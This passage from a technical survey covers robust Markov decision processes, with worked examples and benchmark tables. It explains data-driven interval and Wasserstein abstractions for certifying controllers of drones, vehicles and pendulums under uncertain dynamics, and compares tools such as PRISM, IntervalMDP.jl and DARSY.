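For s-rectangular sets, the worst-case guarantee also depends on whether nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, two actions depend on the same unknown number x, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The expected reward is 100 − 50x for action a and 50 + 50x for action b. If nature sees the action, it picks x = 0.9 after a and x = 0.1 after b, so the agent gets 55 either way. If nature chooses without seeing the action, its best choice is x = 0.5, and the agent gets 75.

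The agent can guarantee 75 by tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b, because the two rewards average 75 for every x. An agent that always picks a is guaranteed only 55, since x might be 0.9. This is why optimal policies for s-rectangular sets may have to be random.

If x represents a physical constant such as a mass, it can't depend on the action, so the guarantee of 55 from an (s,a)-rectangular analysis is too pessimistic. The higher guarantee also has a drawback, because it averages over the coin toss. If x is 0.9, the expected reward is still only 55 in the runs where the coin selects action a. Grand-Clément also notes that random decisions can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example in healthcare.

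### Static and dynamic uncertainty

Under static uncertainty, each state-action pair keeps the same transition distribution from the ambiguity set at every visit, whereas under dynamic uncertainty the distribution can change between visits. Uncertainty about an object's mass is static, while uncertainty about road grip that changes with unrecorded weather is closer to dynamic.

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the guarantee is often the same whether nature must keep its choice of distributions or can change it between visits to a state. Iyengar showed this for discounted rewards. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) extended the result to undiscounted total rewards, which include the probability of eventually reaching a goal, for interval sets and many others. The result holds because, once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary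 MDP whose "actions" are the permitted distributions. Such an MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at every visit to a state, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice.

This argument fails when there is a deadline, because the worst choice may depend on the number of steps left. For example, sending the drone down a slow but safe route does no harm early on but guarantees failure near the deadline. Robust value iteration with a deadline computes the dynamic guarantee, which is also valid for a static system but may be lower than necessary.

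The difference between static and dynamic uncertainty can be large when the agent can learn during operation. Grand-Clément gives an example with two candidate models, in which the agent goes left or right in each round. In one model, going left always earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Under static uncertainty, the agent can toss a coin in the first round, see from the result which model is true, and collect the reward in every later round. This guarantees an expected reward of 9.5 over ten rounds. Under dynamic uncertainty, the agent learns nothing about the second round from the first, and the best guarantee is 5.

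Replacing the two models with an interval also reduces the guarantee to 5, even under static uncertainty, because the interval includes a model in which both directions succeed half the time and learning doesn't help.

### A few candidate models, and priors over models

When the engineers can list the possible models, they can use that list as the ambiguity set instead of enclosing the models in intervals. A multi-environment MDP is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The same MDP in the set is the true one throughout. To verify an existing policy that depends only on the current state, the engineers verify it separately in each MDP and take the lowest result, so the computation time is proportional to the number of MDPs.

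Synthesis is much harder, because the best policy may have to infer from experience which environment it is in. The problem is a special case of planning with partial observation, with the environment as a hidden part of the state. Suilen and colleagues report that this structure helps. Deciding whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment MDPs, so an algorithm can do it with a polynomial amount of memory. The same problem is EXPTIME-complete for partially observable MDPs in general, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

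The guarantee covers only the environments on the list. Verifying models of drones with masses of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 kg proves nothing about a 1.1 kg drone without a further argument about the masses in between.

A parametric MDP can represent the whole range because each transition probability is a function of a few unknown parameters, as in the example of the rover with two satellite channels. Researchers usually use parametric MDPs for parameter synthesis, which looks for a parameter value at which every policy meets the specification, whereas a robust guarantee requires one policy that meets it at every value.

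Sometimes the engineers also know how likely different parameter values are, for example from years of weather records for a drone that flies in uncertain weather. They can then ask for a guarantee that covers 99% of days instead of every possible day, which removes much of the pessimism from extreme cases. If the policy is fixed in advance, sampling is enough to establish such a guarantee. The engineers draw days at random from the distribution, build a model for each day and verify the policy in every model. If they draw 299 days and the policy passes on all of them, they can say with 95% confidence that it meets the specification on at least 99% of days.

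Suilen and colleagues distinguish two versions of the synthesis problem. If the operators can observe the weather before take-off, they can compute a separate policy for each day. If they can't, a single policy has to work in all conditions, and the guarantee is usually lower. In both versions, all the storms may fall in the remaining 1%, so this kind of certificate doesn't cover a flight that must take place in a storm. The certificate also depends on the distribution being correct, whereas a worst-case guarantee needs only the range.

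### When to stop iterating

With a deadline, robust value iteration stops after K rounds. Without one, it approaches the answer gradually, and most software stops when the values hardly change from one round to the next. The estimate can still be far from the answer at that point. Suppose that in each step a vehicle crashes with probability one in ten million and completes its trip with the same probability, so that it eventually crashes with probability one half. Value iteration starts its estimate at 0 and raises it to one in ten million in the first round. If the software stops when no value changes by more than one in a million, it stops after that round and returns one in ten million instead of one half.

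These estimates approach the answer from below, so stopping early leaves a lower bound on the probability of success valid, though lower than necessary. But it can make an upper bound on the probability of a crash too low and so produce a false certificate. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that both PRISM, a long-established model checker, and IntervalMDP.jl, a newer package for interval MDPs, used stopping rules without a guarantee.

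Their own algorithm computes a second sequence of estimates from above and stops when the two sequences are close enough. If the agent can wait in a loop forever, the upper estimate for a state in the loop can stay far too high indefinitely, because the estimated value of waiting equals that upper estimate. The algorithm therefore merges each such loop into a single state and removes the option of waiting.

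Merging works if all the distributions permitted for an action have the same possible next states, so the user must again know which transitions exist. For some objectives, the only algorithm available without this knowledge that has a guaranteed stopping rule may need exponential space. The prototype solved models with a million states in under a minute. It also accepts L1 sets, L2 sets (which limit the Euclidean distance from the estimate) and general linear constraints.

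### Tools and recent algorithms

General-purpose software mostly handles interval MDPs. In 2024, Suilen and colleagues wrote that support for robust MDPs was still limited. The model checkers PRISM and Storm could both verify interval MDPs. PRISM had slightly more support for building them, and Storm was stronger on parametric MDPs. Suilen and colleagues listed L1 sets, s-rectangular sets and a wider range of objectives as features that tool developers should add.

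These computations have become considerably faster, partly because the worst-case distribution for each state-action pair can be found independently, so a graphics processor can solve for many at once. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) compared their package, IntervalMDP.jl, with the two other tools they knew of that ran value iteration on interval MDPs. On the largest model, with a deadline of 200 steps, bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds, PRISM took 1,235, and IntervalMDP.jl took 372 on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics processor. On small models, the overhead of using the graphics processor outweighed the gain.

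Robust policy iteration is an alternative to value iteration. It starts with any policy, computes the policy's worst-case values, switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed discount factor and any closed and bounded (s,a)-rectangular set, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions.

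Each round still requires solving nature's problem exactly for the current policy. For L1 sets and L∞ sets, which are intervals of equal half-width around the estimates, they showed that the whole computation is strongly polynomial, so the number of arithmetic operations depends on the size of the model but not on how many digits its probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) had already shown this for L∞ sets.

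For Lp sets where p is a whole number above 1, including L2 sets, computing the worst-case value exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of p-th roots exceeds a given whole number. For square roots, this has been an open problem since 1976. Tools can still approximate the worst-case value efficiently.

The bound on the number of rounds contains the factor log(1−γ)/log γ, which is 1 for γ = 0.5 and about 460 for γ = 0.99. This factor grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the theorem does not cover undiscounted specifications such as reaching a goal eventually. In practice, the method seems to need far fewer rounds than the bound. Asadi and colleagues ran it on models with up to 256 states, and on four standard benchmarks it finished within a few dozen rounds. A fifth model, which they designed to be difficult, needed a number of rounds proportional to its number of states.

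Robust synthesis normally returns one action per state, which is inconvenient if another component, such as a learned controller, should make the detailed decisions. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, instead compute a set of allowed actions for each state. The specification holds for every model in the ambiguity set, whichever allowed actions the controller picks. Their method maximizes the total number of allowed actions, and they applied it to models with hundreds of thousands of states.

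Their introductory example shows how wider intervals restrict the controller. A robot can reach its goal with one fast move, which succeeds with probability 0.78 ± ε, or with two medium-speed moves, each safer than the fast one. The specification requires a success probability of at least 0.65. With ε = 0.05, the robot may use either speed. With ε = 0.1, it may use only the fast move, which still succeeds with probability at least 0.68. The medium speed requires two successful moves, and the wider intervals lower the worst-case probability of each.

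## Finite abstractions of continuous systems built from data

Counting transitions works only if the system keeps returning to the same states. A drone's position and velocity vary continuously, so no two transitions in its log start from exactly the same state. The usual remedy is a finite abstraction, which divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of an interval MDP. The robust Bellman equation then applies as before, but the probability intervals must also cover the error from treating all points in a cell as one state when their transition probabilities differ.

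### Dividing the state space into cells

In the simplest version, engineers choose a bounded region that contains the starting states and the goal, and divide it into a rectangular grid of cells. One extra abstract state, the sink, represents everything outside the region, and entering it counts as failure. A cell counts as part of the goal only if all its points are in the goal, and as unsafe if any of its points is unsafe. The actions are a finite list of control inputs, and the controller applies the same input throughout a cell.

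An invented example shows why ordinary counting fails here. A cart moves along a track divided into cells one metre long. Each push moves it forward 2 metres, plus a random error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, but the engineers don't know the distance or the error range. They place the cart in the middle of the cell from 0 to 1 and push it, repeating this 1,000 times, and every time it stops in the cell from 2 to 3. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of this transition is 0.996 to 1.

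That interval is correct for the middle of the cell. When the cart starts at either end, it stops between 2 and 3 only half the time. More pushes from the middle narrow the interval but don't make it more correct for the ends.

Starting from random points in the cell doesn't solve the problem either. The observed frequency then approaches 0.75, the average over the cell, but a policy may bring the cart to the same end of the cell every time. A valid interval has to contain the transition probability from every point in the cell, so here it must cover 0.5 to 1.

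### Carrying a guarantee back to the real system

Let T(t | x, u) be the probability that the system moves from the point x into cell t under input u. For each cell s and action a, the abstraction has a set 𝒫(s, a) of permitted distributions over cells. The main condition is that 𝒫(s, a) must contain the true distribution T(· | x, u) for every point x in s, where u is the input that belongs to action a.

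If the starting states and the labels "goal" and "unsafe" also match, the rule "x lies in cell s" is a probabilistic simulation relation between the abstraction and the system. Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues prove that any policy for the abstraction then succeeds on the real system with at least the guaranteed probability. To run the policy, the controller finds the cell that contains the current state and applies that cell's input.

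For a reach-while-avoid task with a deadline, the proof is short. Let W_k(x) be the true probability of success from x with k steps left, and V_k(s) the guarantee computed for cell s. Suppose the guarantees for k−1 steps are valid at every point of every cell. Then, for any x in s,

W_k(x) ≥ Σ T(t | x, u) V_{k−1}(t) ≥ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(t) V_{k−1}(t) = V_k(s),

where the sums run over all cells t. The first inequality replaces the success probability at each landing point with the guarantee for its cell. The second holds because the true probabilities are among nature's options. With no steps left the guarantee is valid because the labels match, so it is valid for every k.

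Nature's choice now represents the system's unknown position within the cell as well as the unknown true model. Since that position differs from visit to visit, nature must be free to change its choice between visits, even if the system's dynamics never change.

The relation holds in only one direction. Samari and colleagues call such abstractions sound but not complete, because a policy that meets the specification may still exist for the real system even if none exists for the abstraction. A certified bound of zero is therefore not evidence that the system is unsafe.

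### Turning each observed transition into a box

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, build the intervals from recorded triples (x, u, x⁺) of state, input and next state. They assume that x⁺ = f(x, u, η), where the noise η is drawn independently from the same distribution at every step. The function f and the noise distribution are unknown, and the data don't include the noise values.

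What the engineers must supply is a Lipschitz constant L such that

‖f(x₁, u, η) − f(x₂, u, η)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for all states x₁ and x₂, every input and every noise value. In other words, if two identical drones start a distance d apart, receive the same command and meet the same gust, they end up at most L × d apart.

For a given cell and input, the construction runs as follows:

1. Collect all M samples that start in the cell and use that input.
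2. Around each observed next state, draw a box that extends in every direction by L times the distance from the sample's starting point to the farthest point of the cell. If the recorded input differed slightly from the intended one, enlarge the box further, using a second Lipschitz constant for inputs.
3. For each target cell, count the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that touch it.
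4. Compute the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval from the number inside, and the upper end from the number touching.
5. Repeat this for every cell and input, and solve the resulting interval MDP by robust value iteration.

The boxes make up for the missing noise values. Consider one sample and the unknown gust that produced it. If the system had started anywhere else in the cell and met the same gust, it would have landed somewhere in the box. Let F(η) be the set of all points where the system could land from the cell under noise η. From any particular x in the cell, the system is sure to land in the target t if F(η) lies inside t, and it can land there only if F(η) touches t. Therefore

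Pr[F(η) lies inside t] ≤ T(t | x, u) ≤ Pr[F(η) touches t].

The two outer probabilities do not depend on x, so bounding them covers every point in the cell. Each sample gives one independent trial of both events. The engineers see only the box, which may be larger than F(η), so they may undercount the sets inside the target and overcount those touching it. Both errors widen the interval but leave it valid. A union bound over all the intervals gives the confidence level for the whole abstraction.

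For the cart, L is 1, since two carts that receive the same push stay the same distance apart. Pushes from the middle of the cell give boxes one metre wide. All of them touch the cell from 2 to 3, but a box fits inside it only if the two line up exactly, so the interval runs from 0 to 1, which is valid but uninformative. A finer grid doesn't help, because the boxes and the target cells shrink together.

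Nazeri and colleagues instead divide each starting cell into smaller pieces, called voxels, and keep the target cells at full size. With two voxels and 1,000 pushes from the middle of each, the cart's boxes are half a metre wide and about half of them fit inside the target. The cell's interval runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound among its voxels, here about 0.47 to 1, which is close to the true range of 0.5 to 1.

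The test case was a car that had to cross a small maze to a goal, with noise affecting its position, speed and steering. Building the abstraction from 200 million simulated transitions, on a 12 × 12 grid with nine voxels per cell, took 72 minutes. Computing the policy took less than a second. The method gave useful bounds with four or nine voxels per cell, but vacuous ones with a single voxel.

The reason is the same as for the cart. The car's next position is its current position plus a displacement, so L is again 1 and every box is at least as wide as a cell. The goal is a square with sides of length 1, apparently the size of one cell. No box fits inside it, so nature can always send the car to a neighbouring cell instead.

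The paper's 95% confidence level needs a correction. For each voxel, the method computes intervals for 121 inputs and keeps the input with the best interval. The paper divides the error probability of 0.05 by 10,000, slightly more than the number of transitions in the final model. But choosing the best interval favours inputs with lucky samples, so the division should also cover the intervals for discarded inputs, which brings the total to about 23 million. This correction would widen the intervals by only about a quarter, because their width depends on the logarithm of the number of intervals. Later versions of the method avoid the problem by assigning one fixed input to each action.

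### From known equations to unknown ones

Earlier methods required more knowledge of the system. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, with known matrices A and B, so only the noise distribution has to come from data. Knowing the matrices lets the controller correct for the system's position within a cell. Each action is a target, such as the centre of cell 12, rather than a fixed input, and the controller calculates the input needed to aim for that target from the exact current state. Where the system lands then depends only on the target and the noise, so engineers can estimate the transition probabilities by adding recorded noise samples to the target.

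The method handled abstractions with hundreds of millions of transitions. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023), an overview of this work, describes a comparison of the interval MDP with an ordinary MDP that had the same states and actions but used observed frequencies instead of intervals. The controllers from the ordinary MDP reached the goal much less often than predicted, while the bounds from the interval MDP held.

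In the drone study, Badings and colleagues allowed A and B to depend on parameters known only to lie in a set, such as the drone's mass. The controller chooses inputs as if the mass were 1 kg, and the engineers calculate every error that another mass in the range could cause. Each noise sample then gives a set of possible landing points, and the engineers count how many of these sets lie inside each target cell and how many touch it. The Lipschitz method uses the same two counts, but here the sets come from known equations.

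They also used this technique to split up a large system. A building with five rooms has ten state variables, one for the temperature of each room and one for each radiator. Analysing even two rooms together needed more memory than the computer had. They therefore analysed each room separately and treated heat from its neighbours as an unknown disturbance, limited by the largest temperature difference that the specification allows, 5 °C. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of rooms. However, the guarantee for each room has to hold even if the neighbouring rooms always have the worst permitted temperatures.

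Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) treated nonlinear systems in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, published several months before the box method. They assumed that the next state is f(x, u) plus noise, with f unknown. They sampled f without noise and used bounds on its rate of change to find inputs that bring every point of a cell into an enlarged copy of a target cell. A larger copy is easier to reach from the whole cell, but it leaves more doubt about where the system lands. Without any enlargement, the certified probability fell from 0.76 to 0 for a pendulum and from 0.57 to 0.22 for a parked car.

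The same experiments also tested Clopper-Pearson intervals in place of the scenario approach, a general theory of optimization with random samples that Badings and colleagues had used to compute their lower bounds. With the same 10,000 noise samples, this change raised the certified probability for the car from 0.49 to 0.57.

This method needs separate samples of the noise and of the noise-free dynamics. A simulator can supply them if its noise can be switched off, but a flight log contains only their combined effect. The box method removed this requirement and allowed the noise to enter the dynamics in any way. The drawback is that its boxes cover the whole starting cell.

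Researchers have since applied these abstractions to more complex specifications. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses one construction for linear systems with unknown noise and another for nonlinear systems with a Lipschitz bound. It notes that the enlarged boxes can touch cells that no observed transition entered. The intervals for the transition probabilities into those cells start at zero, which complicates verifying specifications that depend on which transitions exist.

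### Treating each coordinate separately

A grid with κ divisions on each of n axes has κⁿ cells. An ordinary, or flat, abstraction stores two bounds for every combination of starting cell, action and target cell, or 2κ²ⁿ numbers per action. With 50 divisions on each of three axes, that is about 31 billion numbers per action.

The factored abstraction of Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues stores intervals for each axis instead. It projects every box onto the axes and counts how often the box's extent on each axis lies inside or touches each of that axis's 50 divisions. The probability of landing in a cell is the product of the probabilities on the separate axes. For one starting cell and action, the three-dimensional grid needs 150 intervals instead of 125,000. The total falls to 2nκⁿ⁺¹ numbers per action, which still grows exponentially with n because the method must process every starting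 cell.

Factoring also gives tighter bounds from the same samples. Part of the gain comes from dividing β among fewer intervals, but in the three-dimensional example, having fewer intervals reduces the number of samples needed for a given width by only about 23%.

The flat method also allows nature too much freedom. In an invented example with four axes, the box lies inside the middle division of each axis 70% of the time and otherwise straddles the boundary with a neighbouring division. Only the neighbour on the first axis is unsafe. The factored method limits the probability of entering it to 0.3. In the flat abstraction, eight cells have an unsafe first coordinate, and a box that straddles several boundaries raises the upper bound of every such cell it touches. Nature can give all eight cells their upper bounds at once, so the flat method allows an unsafe probability of 0.66, even with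 unlimited data.

Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues compared the two methods on five simulated systems. In the table, the bounds are certified probabilities of success at 95% confidence, and the sample counts are per state-action pair.

| System | Variables | Memory, flat | Memory, factored | 1,000 samples, flat | 1,000 samples, factored | 25,000 samples, flat | 25,000 samples, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
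| Double integrator | 2 | 32 MB | 11 MB | 90.14% | 91.76% | 99.63% | 99.70% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 162 MB | 35 MB | 34.97% | 49.41% | 89.27% | 90.84% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 369 MB | 140 MB | 7.38% | 9.35% | 88.79% | 90.17% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.09% | 26.80% | 86.06% | 92.19% |
| Planar robot | 4 | 80.2 GB | 3.4 GB | – | 50.15% | – | 86.84% |

The double integrator is a mass that moves along a line. The mountain car is too weak to drive straight out of a valley, so it has to rock back and forth. The unicycle is a vehicle that steers around an obstacle, and its state consists of its position and heading. The flat method could not build the planar robot's abstraction on the computer used, which had 18 GB of memory.

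The gains were largest for systems with more than two variables and few samples. On the two-dimensional systems with 25,000 samples, the bounds improved by less than two percentage points. Memory use fell by a factor of 15 for the unicycle and 24 for the robot, far less than the theoretical factors of 833 and 6,750, because both programs store sparse models, which omit most entries.

With 25,000 samples per pair, the factored method took 1,017 seconds to build the unicycle's abstraction, and the flat method took 1,810. The robot's factored abstraction took about two and a quarter hours to build. These times exclude computing the policy, so they do not show which method is faster overall.

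The gain requires the noise on each coordinate to be independent of the noise on the others, given the current state and input. The coordinates may still influence each other through the current state, as a vehicle's heading affects its next position.

Suppose a gust is equally likely to push a drone north-east or south-west. On each axis, both directions have probability one half, so multiplying gives north-east a probability of one quarter instead of the true one half. Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues prove that wider intervals on the axes cannot fix this, because a set containing only product distributions cannot include the true distribution, which is not a product. The axes need to be independent only at the resolution of the grid, so dependence within cells is harmless.

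The benchmarks meet the condition because their simulators draw the noise for each coordinate separately, but real noise often would not meet it. For example, a random force that acts on a mass throughout a time step changes its position and velocity together, whereas the double integrator has separate noise on each. A change of coordinates can sometimes restore independence, but the edges of the goal and the obstacles may then not line up with the grid.

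### DARSY and where its bounds lose probability

Until recently, anyone who wanted to use these methods on a new system had to write much of the software. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) present DARSY, which they believe is the first general-purpose tool. The user supplies a simulator that can start from any chosen state, a Lipschitz constant and a specification. DARSY builds the abstraction with the box method and returns a policy and its certified bound.

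The specification can be more complex than reach-while-avoid. In one benchmark, a vehicle that has driven through a wet area must cross a carpet before it enters the goal. The tool converts such a rule into a small automaton that records what has happened so far, and plans over pairs of cells and automaton states. The tool accepts specifications that a run can satisfy in finite time, and safety specifications with a time limit. For "stay safe forever", unseen transitions always make the certified probability zero, as with the vehicle that might leave the road. Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues give a test that detects such specifications before the engineers compute any intervals.

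Unseen transitions also affect tasks with a deadline. With 1,000 samples on one of DARSY's smaller benchmarks, the upper bound on the transition probability to a cell that no box touches would be about 1.7%. The worst-case distribution could therefore place all the probability not required by the lower bounds on fewer than 60 of the worst unseen cells.

DARSY avoids this by sampling in two phases. It uses a small first batch to find which cells the system is likely to enter, and a second, independent batch to compute the intervals for those cells. It redirects transitions to all other cells to the sink, with a single upper bound on their probability. This is valid because the sink counts as failure, so redirecting a transition there can only lower the guarantee.

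The following certified probabilities of success hold with 99.9% confidence. The numbers of samples are again per state-action pair.

| Benchmark | Variables | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature control | 2 | 0.768 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| Temperature control | 4 | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 |
| Vehicle avoiding obstacles | 3 | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 |
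| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 |

On all 13 benchmarks, the simulated success rate was at least as high as the bound, and often much higher. For the first four rows, the policies computed from 1,000 samples succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs, including the mountain car policy, whose bound was 0.055.

In the two-dimensional temperature problem, a rough calculation puts the sink's upper bound with 1,000 samples at about 1.7% per step if no box ever leaves the likely cells. Losing that much at each of 15 steps, the deadline in the paper's example of a safety task, leaves a probability of 0.768, which equals the certified figure. The allowance for events that never occurred would therefore account for the whole gap between the bound and the simulations.

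The loss is greater for the mountain car because it needs many more steps. If it takes 105 steps and the sink is again the only loss, the bounds for the three sample sizes are 0.07, 0.770 and 0.974, close to those in the table. The loss per step is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so a task with ten times as many steps needs roughly ten times as many samples per pair for the same bound.

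With 1,000 samples, the pendulum's policy succeeded in only 10.8% of simulations, because the search for a policy has almost nothing to maximise when the bound is zero. For such cases, DARSY offers a two-layer abstraction that groups neighbouring cells into blocks and computes intervals for the blocks as well. A box that straddles two cells, and so lies inside neither, may still lie inside a block that contains both. A block that the system rarely enters also gets one small upper bound instead of the sum of its cells' upper bounds.

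With 100,000 samples, the two-layer version raised the pendulum's bound from 0.622 to 0.743. On a one-dimensional temperature problem with about 1,000 cells, it raised the bound from 0 to 0.738. On most other benchmarks, the bound rose by a few percentage points at most. Occasionally it fell slightly, because the intervals for blocks use up part of the permitted error probability. The two-layer version also takes longer to solve. For the four-dimensional temperature problem, computing the policy took about 70 seconds with ordinary intervals and about 500 with two layers.

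## Ambiguity sets around an unknown noise distribution

The box method estimates each cell's transition probabilities from samples that start in that cell. If the engineers know the equations of motion and only the noise distribution is unknown, they can pool all the samples in the log, because the noise has the same distribution in every cell. They then need a single ambiguity set, around the noise distribution, and can derive every transition probability from it.

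This requires recovering the noise from the log. If the next state is f(x, a) plus noise, the noise is the observed next state minus f(x, a). If the noise enters in some other way, it can be recovered only if different noise values lead to different next states. *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2024) studies a pendulum in random wind, where the torque depends on the wind speed times the cosine of the pendulum's angle. When the cosine is zero, the wind has no effect, so the engineers have to use transitions from other positions to recover its speed. The accuracy of the recovered values also depends on the accuracy of the equations. An error in a drone's assumed mass would appear in the recovered values as extra wind that changes with the thrust.

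### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance treats a probability distribution as a pile of material. It is the least cost of rearranging one pile into another, where moving an amount m over a distance r costs m × r. For distributions P and Q on finitely many points,

W₁(P, Q) = the minimum, over all transport plans π, of Σ π(x, y) |x − y|,

where π(x, y) is the amount moved from x to y, and the plan must use up exactly P and produce exactly Q.

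Suppose gusts push a drone 0 metres half the time and 1 metre the other half. If the 1-metre gusts instead pushed it 1.1 metres, the transport plan would move half the probability by 0.1 metres, giving a Wasserstein distance of 0.05. If a tenth of all gusts instead pushed it 10 metres and only four tenths pushed it 1 metre, the plan would move 0.1 of the probability by 9 metres, giving a distance of 0.9. The L1 distance used in the Weissman bound is larger for the first change (1.0) than for the second (0.2), because it ignores how far the probability moves.

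The choice of distance matters when the noise varies continuously. The empirical distribution puts probability 1/N on each of the N recorded samples. Its L1 distance from any continuous distribution is 2, the maximum, however large N is, but its Wasserstein distance from the true distribution shrinks as the samples fill in the range.

The ambiguity set is the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, which contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the empirical one. Suppose a crash requires a gust that differs from every recorded gust by at least D. The crash probability is then at most ε/D for every distribution in the ball, because moving more probability that far would put the distribution more than ε from the empirical one. With ε = 0.01 metres and D = 0.5 metres, the bound is 2%.

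A common variant, W₂, squares the distances before averaging and takes the square root at the end. This gives long moves more weight, and the corresponding crash bound is (ε/D)².

### How large the ball must be

The radius has to be large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with confidence 1−β. Gracia and colleagues assume that the noise lies in a known bounded region of width φ. For W₁, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, their radius is

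ε = g(N) + φ √( 2 ln(1/β) / N ).

The term g(N) bounds the average distance between the true distribution and an empirical one, and the other term allows for an unlucky sample. (The published formula multiplies the last term by √d, where d is the number of noise variables. This distance does not need the factor, and the radii printed for the experiments with two noise variables match the version without it.)

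The dependence on d comes from g. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) established how fast the distance shrinks, but without usable constants. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) provides them. For noise in a cube with sides of length 1, g is (0.73 ln N + 1)/√N for d = 2 and 1.94/N^(1/6) for d = 6. For d ≥ 3, g shrinks as N^(−1/d). Starting from 10,000 samples, halving g takes about 5.4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

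The full radius for β = 10⁻⁹ is then:

| Samples | Radius, d = 2 | Radius, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.395 | 0.817 |
| 10,000 | 0.142 | 0.482 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 0.200 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.091 |

A ball of radius 0.5 around the centre of the cube contains every distribution on the cube and requires no data. In six dimensions, 10,000 samples are therefore almost no better than having no data. Reducing g to 0.01 takes about 1.3 million samples for d = 2 and 53 trillion for d = 6.

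A better theorem could not help much with this, because a million points in a six-dimensional cube are sparse. Even if they formed a perfect grid, each would represent a small cube with sides of 0.1, and the distance from the uniform distribution would be 0.043. Fournier's bound of 0.194 is therefore at most 4.5 times too large for uniform noise.

The rate at which the radius shrinks depends on the dimension of the noise, not of the state. The pendulum has two state variables, but the wind is a single number, so d = 1 and the radius shrinks as 1/√N. Fournier also cites results for noise that has many coordinates but stays close to a lower-dimensional surface, where the rate depends on the true dimension of the distribution.

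Some limit on extreme values has to come from outside the data, and here it is the assumption that the noise stays in a bounded region. If one gust in a million pushes the drone a million metres, it adds 1 metre to the average push, and so about 1 metre to the distance, but a log of 10,000 gusts will almost certainly not contain one. Fournier's bounds on the average distance also hold for unbounded noise if the q-th moment, the average of |w|^q, is finite for a large enough q. For W₁, q has to exceed 2 when d = 2 and 1.2 when d = 6, but the constants are very large near these limits. To keep the bound within a factor of two of its value for bounded noise (on the paper's scale), q must be about 9.4 when d = 2 and 6.4 when d = 6. A high-confidence radius requires still lighter tails than a bound on the average.

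### From the noise to a policy

Gracia and colleagues turn the ball into a finite model in the following way:

1. Divide the state space into cells, as in other abstractions.
2. Pretend that the empirical distribution is the true one. For each cell, action and noise sample, compute the set of points where the system could land from that cell. The fractions of these sets that lie inside and that touch a target cell are the lower and upper bounds on the transition probability.
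3. Enlarge the resulting interval MDP to allow for the other distributions in the ball. If changing the noise by r changes the next state by at most L × r, then the next-state distribution is within L × ε of the one computed from the samples. Nature may therefore start from any distribution permitted in step 2 and move probability between cells at a total cost of up to L × ε.
4. Compute a policy for this robust MDP by robust value iteration.

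The intervals in step 2 include no allowance for statistical error, because the empirical distribution is known exactly. All the statistical uncertainty is in the radius, so the confidence level is the same for 100 cells as for 100,000. Gracia and colleagues contrast this with methods that bound each transition separately, where a finer abstraction can be more uncertain than a coarse one. The advantage is modest, because dividing β among many intervals adds only a logarithmic factor, whereas the ball that provides the single confidence statement shrinks only at the rate N^(−1/d).

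Two features of the construction lose precision even with unlimited data. First, nature can choose a different noise distribution in every cell and at every visit, although the real noise has the same distribution throughout. Second, the distance for moving probability between two cells is measured between their nearest points, so it is zero for neighbouring cells. Nature can therefore always shift the system into a neighbouring cell, so the grid has to be fine.

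The specification can be any formula in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), which describes finite runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One case study uses a rule about water and a carpet similar to the one in DARSY's benchmark, and, like DARSY, the method handles it with an automaton.

The paper maps the certified lower bounds for the pendulum. For every system, it reports the average gap across cells between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success. A gap of 0 means the bounds determine the probability, whether it is high or low. All results hold with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

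| System | Noise samples | Radius | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in wind | 10,000 | 0.177 | 0.744 |
| Pendulum in wind | 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.076 |
| Pendulum in wind | 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Vehicle with water and carpet | 10,000 | 0.283 | 0.494 |
| Vehicle with water and carpet | 1,000,000 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Vehicle with water and carpet | 10,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
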